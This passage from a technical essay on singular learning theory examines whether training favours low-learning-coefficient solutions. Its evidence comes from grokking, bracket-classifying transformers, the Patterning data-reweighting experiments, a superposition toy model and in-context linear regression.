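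Unlike the coefficient estimates, the score for sorting into groups stays the same when all the weights of a layer are multiplied by the same positive number, so uniform shrinkage cannot explain the fall. Weight decay can still reorganise a network by making some weights much smaller than others. The score is also not an estimate of λ, and the two need not change together.

### Initial scale and the lazy phase

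Several accounts explain the delay in grokking without using λ. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) relates it to changes in the size of the weights, for images, language and molecules as well as arithmetic. Kumar and co-authors describe grokking as a transition from "lazy" to "rich" training, in which the network first fits the training data while its internal features barely change, then changes those features and finds a solution that generalises.

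The quadratic network shows why the initial scale matters. Multiplying a hidden unit's tables by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² leaves its output unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by α² and divides the gradient for the tables by α. Relative to their own size, the outgoing weights then change α⁴ times as fast as before, and the tables 1/α² times as fast. With α = 2, the outgoing weights therefore speed up 64-fold relative to the tables. The network then fits the training set almost entirely by changing its outgoing weights, which is the memorising solution with frozen tables.

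Without weight decay, gradient flow cannot remove this imbalance. For each hidden unit it conserves

|s_j|² + |t_j|² − 2·|v_j|²

which plays the same role as the matrix D in deep linear networks. A unit that starts with large tables can never end with small ones. Weight decay makes the quantity shrink exponentially, so it gradually weakens the influence of the starting point. This gives initial scale and weight decay a common part in the delay: the scale determines how lazy training is at first, and decay can bring the lazy phase to an end.

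The lazy-to-rich account is compatible in principle with the one based on λ, because λ is meant to rank the solutions, not to predict when training moves from one to the other. But the lazy-to-rich account already explains why the memorising solution comes first and why the features change later. λ adds to this explanation only if the generalising solution has the lower coefficient, and neither their formulas nor a count of training equations shows that it does.

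### Grokking with a single value of λ

Grokking can also happen without weight decay and without any difference in λ between minima. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that it occurs without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. The task is to predict a label y, which is 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals ε·y, where ε is small. It determines the label perfectly but is weak. The other d inputs form a vector z of random numbers unrelated to the label. The model is

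f = u·v·(ε·y) + w·z

where u and v are single weights and w is a list of d weights. A network can partly memorise the n training labels by using accidental correlations between z and y, but it can generalise only through the core feature.

The core feature contributes θ = ε·u·v, and a perfect solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/|w|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy is about 50% when θ is near zero.

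When ε is small and d is less than n, training has a fast phase and a slow one. The weights w quickly settle at the values that best fit the part of the labels that the core feature does not yet explain. Training accuracy can already be high at this stage. The core feature then grows slowly, following approximately

dθ/dt = 2ε·q·θ·(1 − θ)

where q is the fraction of the label variation that the random inputs cannot fit. As θ rises, w shrinks in proportion to 1 − θ, and test accuracy eventually climbs.

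In one set of experiments, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 examples and 360 random inputs, so q is about 0.1. Test accuracy then reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, the equation predicts that this takes about 3,100 units of time when the signal strength ε is 0.01 and about 310 when it is 0.1.

Weight decay is unnecessary here and can prevent generalisation. With decay of strength γ, the final value of θ is 1 − γ/(εq), or zero if that is negative. For ε = 0.01, decay of 0.001 reduces θ to zero and the network never generalises. For ε = 0.1, the same decay leaves θ at 0.9, which is enough for 95% accuracy.

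The learning coefficient of this model is easy to calculate, although the paper does not do so. Without weight decay, the minima of the training loss are the points where uv = 1/ε and w = 0. Near each minimum, the loss is a quadratic function of θ and the d weights in w, so λ is (d + 1)/2 at all of them, or 180.5 in this example. The model has no memorising minimum, only a region that training crosses slowly. The analysis also uses gradient flow, which has no batch noise. Grokking can therefore occur without a preference for lower λ or the noise that might produce one.

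The model is much simpler than a network that learns modular addition, because it receives the useful feature as an input and only has to strengthen it. That network has to construct its waves, and it may pass through real memorising minima on the way. The example shows that a delayed rise in test accuracy is not by itself evidence of a move between basins. Gning and Dohmatob describe their result as similar in spirit to the account of Kumar and co-authors.

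### Separating λ from weight norm

None of these experiments separates λ from the weight norm. Cullen and colleagues did not track the norm, so we can't tell from their curves whether the estimate fell by more than we would expect from smaller weights alone. Repeating the runs at several weight decay settings shows that the pattern is robust, but doesn't separate the two.

A better test would fix the total weight norm by projecting the weights back onto a sphere after every step, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues did for image classifiers. If the estimated learning coefficient still fell during grokking, weight shrinkage could not be the cause. The test would also have to rule out curvature, for example by raising nβ until the estimate stopped changing.

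### Whether the most degenerate fits are Fourier

Even without memorising solutions, it is an open question which generalising fits have the lowest λ. Levine poses it for the quadratic network with at least 2p − 1 hidden units, trained on all p² pairs, where p is any odd number. In a Fourier fit, each active unit uses one frequency k, so its first table is a constant plus a combination of cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and its second table has the same form with b in place of a. The problem is to prove or refute that, in a fixed ball around a Fourier fit, every exact fit with the smallest λ in that ball is also a Fourier fit, apart from units that contribute nothing.

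For p = 3 the answer is yes, because there is only one frequency and every table of three numbers has the required form. Levine therefore proposes starting with p = 5 and nine hidden units. Each unit has at most 13 directions that change the outputs, or 117 in total, but an exact fit has to match 125 numbers. Counting directions alone would suggest that no exact fit exists, yet some are known. They depend on the symmetry of addition, so a formula for units in general position cannot settle the question. Levine suggests using the symmetries to classify the most singular fits, or using computer algebra to search for a non-Fourier one.

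A proof would mean that the most degenerate exact fits near a Fourier solution are also ones that people can read from the weights. The Fourier solutions found in trained networks would then be consistent with a preference for low λ, although weight decay or the starting point could favour the same solutions. If a counterexample showed that some non-Fourier fit had a lower λ, and SGD still regularly found Fourier fits, then a rule based on λ alone would wrongly predict which fits SGD finds.

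Even a proof would not fully explain which frequencies a network learns. Levine notes that they vary from one random seed to the next, and asks in a separate problem how their probabilities depend on width and weight decay. For prime p, differences in λ cannot explain why a network learns one single frequency rather than another. Multiplying every a, b and answer c by the same nonzero number modulo p only reorders the entries of the tables and outgoing weights, and leaves the loss over all pairs unchanged. A suitable multiplier turns any frequency into any other, so fits that differ only in this way have the same λ. The starting weights, the choice of training pairs or the batch noise must determine which of these fits SGD reaches.

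## Small networks with a known list of solutions

In modular addition, the memorising solution does worse than the generalising one on new examples, so their population losses differ. A cleaner test of the Bayesian prediction needs solutions that are equally good on everything the data source produces, and bracket strings can provide them.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Nested also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree, such as `))((`. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 such strings.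 A network that follows Nested rejects all of them, and one that follows Equal-Count accepts all of them.

The networks were transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer (the parts that combine information from different positions), trained with weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each combination, the team trained 15 networks, using five random initializations and three orderings of the same data. Each network trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each. After training, every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings from the same source, so none had merely memorised the training set. The team probably didn't use plain SGD, because they adapted minGPT, a small open-source transformer whose standard training code uses AdamW, a variant of Adam.

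| Layers | Networks | Rejected no test strings | Rejected at least 90% | Went by the first bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The 18 networks in the last column accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They cannot have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of those they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the rest of the network overrides it on ordinary strings but not on the test strings.

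The other 158 networks, more than half of the total, fit none of these columns. Many rejected an intermediate share of the test strings, so the counts depend on the cut-offs. For example, 20 of the three-layer networks rejected fewer than 10% of the test strings, but only five rejected none.

Networks that follow the same rule can also differ internally. Li and colleagues found two kinds of attention head that track nesting, but some networks followed Nested without any head that met their criteria for tracking nesting. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that, in another bracket task, a network trained from one additional seed reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in a different layer. Counting networks by rule can therefore group together separate regions of parameter space, each with its own λ.

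### How depth, weight decay and chance change the outcome

Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned Nested, but this may not reflect a preference, because a network that small may be unable to learn Nested. Only 2% of the two-layer networks rejected fewer than 20% of the test strings. Three-layer networks varied most.

Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers and Nested in networks with two. It also removed the first-bracket behaviour. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 based their output on the first bracket, while all 60 trained with it learned Equal-Count.

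These results show that regularization does not always favour the same rule. They are compatible with a preference for low λ, because λ depends on the architecture and the rule with the lower λ could change with depth. They are equally compatible with a preference for small weights, if the rule that needs a smaller weight norm also changes with depth. Li and colleagues did not estimate λ.

The share of test strings that a network rejected could change by more than 90 percentage points when only the initialization or only the order of the data changed. The two had about equally large effects. Two runs with the same starting weights could learn different rules because they saw the examples in a different order, whereas in the small deep linear network the starting weights almost completely determined which kind of minimum a run reached. The posterior depends only on which examples are in the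 training set, so it could at most predict the proportion of runs that learn each rule, not the outcome of a particular run.

The proportions also depend on when training stops. Networks that settled on Equal-Count often did so early, whereas those that settled on Nested often did so long after they had learned to classify ordinary strings. By the team's criteria, only 53% of the networks had settled on either rule by the end of training. The late changes show that a network can keep changing its rule while its accuracy stays nearly constant, but the loss may still have been falling, and two thirds of the networks were trained with weight decay.

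### Reweighting the training data

George Wang and Daniel Murfet used this task in *Patterning* to test whether changing λ changes which rule networks learn. They began with 30 of the 270 networks, each with two or three layers, four heads and a weight decay of 0.001. They planned to find training strings that affect one rule's coefficient more than the other's, and then include more of those strings.

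To find such strings, they sampled parameters w around each trained network w* with SGLD, the method that also produces the coefficient estimate. For each of 1,024 training strings x, they calculated a *susceptibility*:

χ_x = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ_x(w) − L(w)]

Here L is the average loss, ℓ_x is the loss on string x, and the covariance is taken over the sampled parameters. Up to a constant factor, χ_x is the rate at which the average of L(w) − L(w*) changes when x gets slightly more weight in the training data. The coefficient estimate is a multiple of that average, so Wang and Murfet interpret a high χ_x as a sign that more copies of x would raise the coefficient.

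That interpretation is only approximate, because the formula changes which parameters the sampler visits but still measures their loss on the old data. Suppose the extra strings increase the curvature of a bowl-shaped minimum by 10% in one direction. The sampler stays closer to the minimum, and the average excess loss on the old data falls by about 9% in that direction. That direction still contributes 1/2 to λ. Susceptibility can therefore reflect a change in curvature when λ has not changed.

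The researchers averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks that rejected the most test strings (91% or slightly more) and the three that rejected the fewest (between 0% and 11%). They then looked for strings with a large difference between the two averages. Two types stood out:

- *Almost nested* strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. They had a high susceptibility in Nested networks.
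- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the string, as in `))()(())`. They had a relatively high susceptibility in Equal-Count networks.

The original training set contained 100,000 strings to accept and 100,000 to reject. For the first new set, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the strings to reject with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 strings to reject and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. Both rules give the right answer on all the added strings, so the new sets provide no direct evidence for one rule over the other.

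They first re-estimated λ for 15 of the original three-layer networks on each data set. They then trained 100 new networks on each set, with ten initializations and ten data orders.

| Training set | Change in the coefficient estimates | Average share of test strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Large rise for Nested, almost none for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
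| More almost equal strings | Fall for both, much larger for Nested | 0.497 |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost equal strings, the effect was smaller and in the opposite direction. Wang and Murfet had expected the almost equal strings to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the strings lowered the coefficient of Nested instead. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for susceptibilities, which describe very small changes, to predict the effects accurately.

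The first result is far too large to be due to chance, and the second probably isn't due to chance either. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 would be about 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, even assuming the largest possible spread, which occurs when every network follows one rule exactly. But the runs were not fully independent, because they shared initializations and data orders.

### Did the rule with the lower coefficient win at first?

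On the original data, most of the new networks learned Equal-Count. This would support a preference for low λ if Equal-Count also had the lower λ, and count against one if Nested did. Wang and Murfet plot the original coefficient estimates but don't give values for the two rules or say which had the lower estimate. They argue from how the estimates and the proportions of networks that learned each rule changed together.

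The mixture of outcomes is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, in which endpoints follow the posterior. If every network had followed one rule exactly, an average of 0.310 would mean that 31% learned Nested and 69% learned Equal-Count. With 200,000 examples, a difference of only 0.07 in λ would produce those odds. A larger difference would push nearly every run to one rule unless the bounded term canceled it. The 100 out of 100 result fits the strong version, but any other sufficiently strong influence on training would also produce it.

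The losses also need to match. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so a network with finite weights never reaches zero loss, even with error-free labels. Wang and Murfet treat both rules as having zero loss, but the losses of trained networks can differ slightly. With 200,000 examples, a difference of about 0.0003 per example is enough to cancel a difference of five in λ. The 99% accuracy requirement does not ensure such a close match, because misclassifying 1% of the strings adds at least 0.007 to the average loss.

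Curvature may also affect the coefficient estimates. Wang and Murfet sampled with nβ = 100 and a pull of strength γ = 500 towards the trained weights. By the formula for a quadratic direction, a direction with curvature 1 then contributes only 17% of what it should to the estimate, and one with curvature 5 contributes half. The estimates for Nested networks could therefore have risen because the extra strings made existing directions steeper, without changing λ.

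The re-estimated networks had also not trained on the new strings, so they may not have been at a minimum of the new loss. Any remaining slope in the loss lowers the estimate, which could explain part of its drop on the set with more almost equal strings.

### λ or the gradients

Reweighting the data changes the geometry around the final solutions, but it also changes the gradient at every step, including the early steps when a network may start to converge on one rule. The same result could therefore occur even if λ had no effect on training.

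A partly trained network may start to detect places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Only the last two positions reveal the problem in an almost nested string, while many positions usually do in an almost equal string. Adding almost equal strings therefore makes early progress towards Nested more useful, and adding almost nested strings makes it less useful. Neither type is easier to reject by counting, because the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by only two in both. This explanation predicts the direction of both results.

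Wang and Murfet suggest that adding a rare type of string has a larger effect than adding a common one, which might explain why almost nested strings had a larger effect than almost equal ones. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. Rarity could matter whether the strings act through λ or through early gradients.

Changing when the reweighting happens could help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could use the extra almost-nested strings only at the start of training and then restore the original data, so that the final loss landscape and its coefficients would be the original ones. If nearly all runs still learned Equal-Count, early gradients would be the likely cause. In a second test, networks that already follow Nested could continue training with the extra strings. If they moved to Equal-Count while the loss stayed constant,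 that would be better evidence that the geometry around the solutions matters.

Wang and Murfet state in a footnote that the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and they count their results as further evidence for it. The coefficient gap and the proportions moved together in both experiments, but an irrelevant measure would match both directions by chance a quarter of the time.

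### Polygons with lower loss and higher λ

The superposition toy model has a more precise list of solutions. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues studied it in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which also provided the pentagon and hexagon used earlier to illustrate the critical sample size. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one of the six inputs in x is nonzero at a time. The matrix W compresses the inputs into two numbers, and Wᵀ reconstructs the inputs from those numbers. The columns of W are the six arrows, and b contains one bias for each output.

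Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss and used it to find 18 families of critical points, where the gradient is zero. They name each family after the shape that its arrows form and the signs of its biases. Some examples are:

| Solution | λ | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square, one positive bias | about 5 (estimated) | 0.10417 |
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
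| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The two pentagons have different λ because they have different numbers of free parameters. In the ordinary pentagon, the sixth input has no effect on the output. The sixth bias can be any negative number and the sixth arrow can be any sufficiently short vector, which gives three free parameters. In the other pentagon, the sixth arrow must be zero and the sixth bias must be 1/12. Fixing these three parameters raises λ by 3/2.

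The team trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In about a quarter of 30 runs, the loss stayed level near one of the known critical points and then dropped quickly to another. The estimated λ rose with each drop. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases", the name Levine uses for the open problem about saddle points. They observed similar plateaus in another 400 runs.

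This order resembles how the posterior changes as the number of examples grows, and how deep linear networks learn one mode at a time. But lower-loss solutions in this model generally have higher λ, so any method that moves from one of these solutions to another with lower loss will usually move to higher λ, whether or not λ influences the method.

The starting points also made a rise in λ likely. The team started the 30 runs close to squares, which have high loss and low λ, to make transitions easier to observe. The 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for only 100 examples, and at that sample size the posterior itself favours simple solutions. Neither set of runs shows that SGD starting from ordinary random weights would visit low-λ solutions first.

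Chen and colleagues propose a *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches from the first to the second at some number of examples. If the bounded terms are equal, the free-energy formula predicts such a switch whenever the loss falls and λ rises, so the hypothesis means that training never moves to a solution with both lower loss and lower λ. When the team included approximate bounded terms, the evidence supported the hypothesis for most of the observed transitions but was inconclusive for two transitions between variants of the square.

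The hypothesis does not require the posterior to switch between solutions at the number of examples used for training. In one sequence, SGD moved from a square to the ordinary pentagon and then to a pentagon with a positive sixth bias. By the paper's approximations, the posterior switches from the square to the ordinary pentagon at about 380 examples, well below the 1,000 used for training. But it switches between the two pentagons at about 1,600, and at 1,000 it still favours the ordinary one by about 31 to 1. SGD's second move was therefore to a solution with lower loss and higher λ that the posterior did not yet favour.

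None of these moves tests the claim about minima of equal loss, because the loss fell each time. The experiments do show that the posterior concentrates near the same critical points where SGD slows down.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a larger network in which the balance between loss and complexity can be adjusted. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters to do linear regression on short sequences. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and

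y = t·x + noise

Each sequence has a single list of eight weights t, called the task, and the network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The training tasks come from a fixed set of M tasks.

One way to solve the problem is to memorise the M tasks, check how well each one fits the earlier pairs, and average them with more weight on those that fit better. The other is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates t directly from the earlier pairs:

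t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y contain the earlier inputs and outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works equally well on new tasks. For any finite M, the memorising method has a lower loss on the training source, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained networks on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one network on an unlimited supply of tasks. With 128 tasks or fewer, networks ended close to the memorising method. With 362 or more, they ended close to ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the memorising method, and their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

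The free-energy formula suggests an explanation. When M is small, the memorising method has both lower loss and lower λ, so nothing favours ridge regression. When M is larger, the memorising method still has lower loss, but its λ is higher because it has to represent more tasks. The network should then learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. As M grows further, the memorising method's advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch should happen even later.

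To check this, the team estimated λ at the end of training. The estimate for networks that memorised the tasks rose with M and passed the ridge estimate at about the values of M where networks began to approach ridge regression temporarily. This agreement is informative because λ could have ordered the two methods the other way round. But the estimates for memorising networks unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32. The team suggests that these networks may not have fully learned the memorising method.

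The λ estimate for ridge regression came from networks that trained with many more tasks and ended at ridge regression. With 64 tasks, the loss function is different, and the network only passes close to ridge regression during training, so it may not be at a minimum there. Its λ could therefore differ from the estimate used in the comparison.

Differences in learning speed could also explain why the network learns ridge regression before it memorises the tasks, without any role for λ. Every training sequence helps the network learn ridge regression, but with M tasks, only about one sequence in M comes from any particular task, so memorising should become slower as M grows. Carroll and colleagues describe a model by Nguyen and Reddy of a related classification task, in which the network learns to use the examples in its input faster than it memorises the answers. The free-energy account also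 requires training time to stand in for the number of examples, and nobody has derived that correspondence for SGD. Carroll and colleagues say that the exact rule governing the change from one solution to the other is still unknown.

The comparison is closest to equal loss at large M, where the memorising method's loss is only slightly lower and every network ended near ridge regression. That fits a preference for the lower λ. But the posterior would eventually move to the memorising method for any finite M, and the networks above the threshold did not leave ridge regression during training. The possible reasons Carroll and colleagues list are insufficient training, limited capacity, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between SGD and the posterior. They also did not show that networks of this size could reach the memorising method at large M, so that solution may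 not have been available to SGD.
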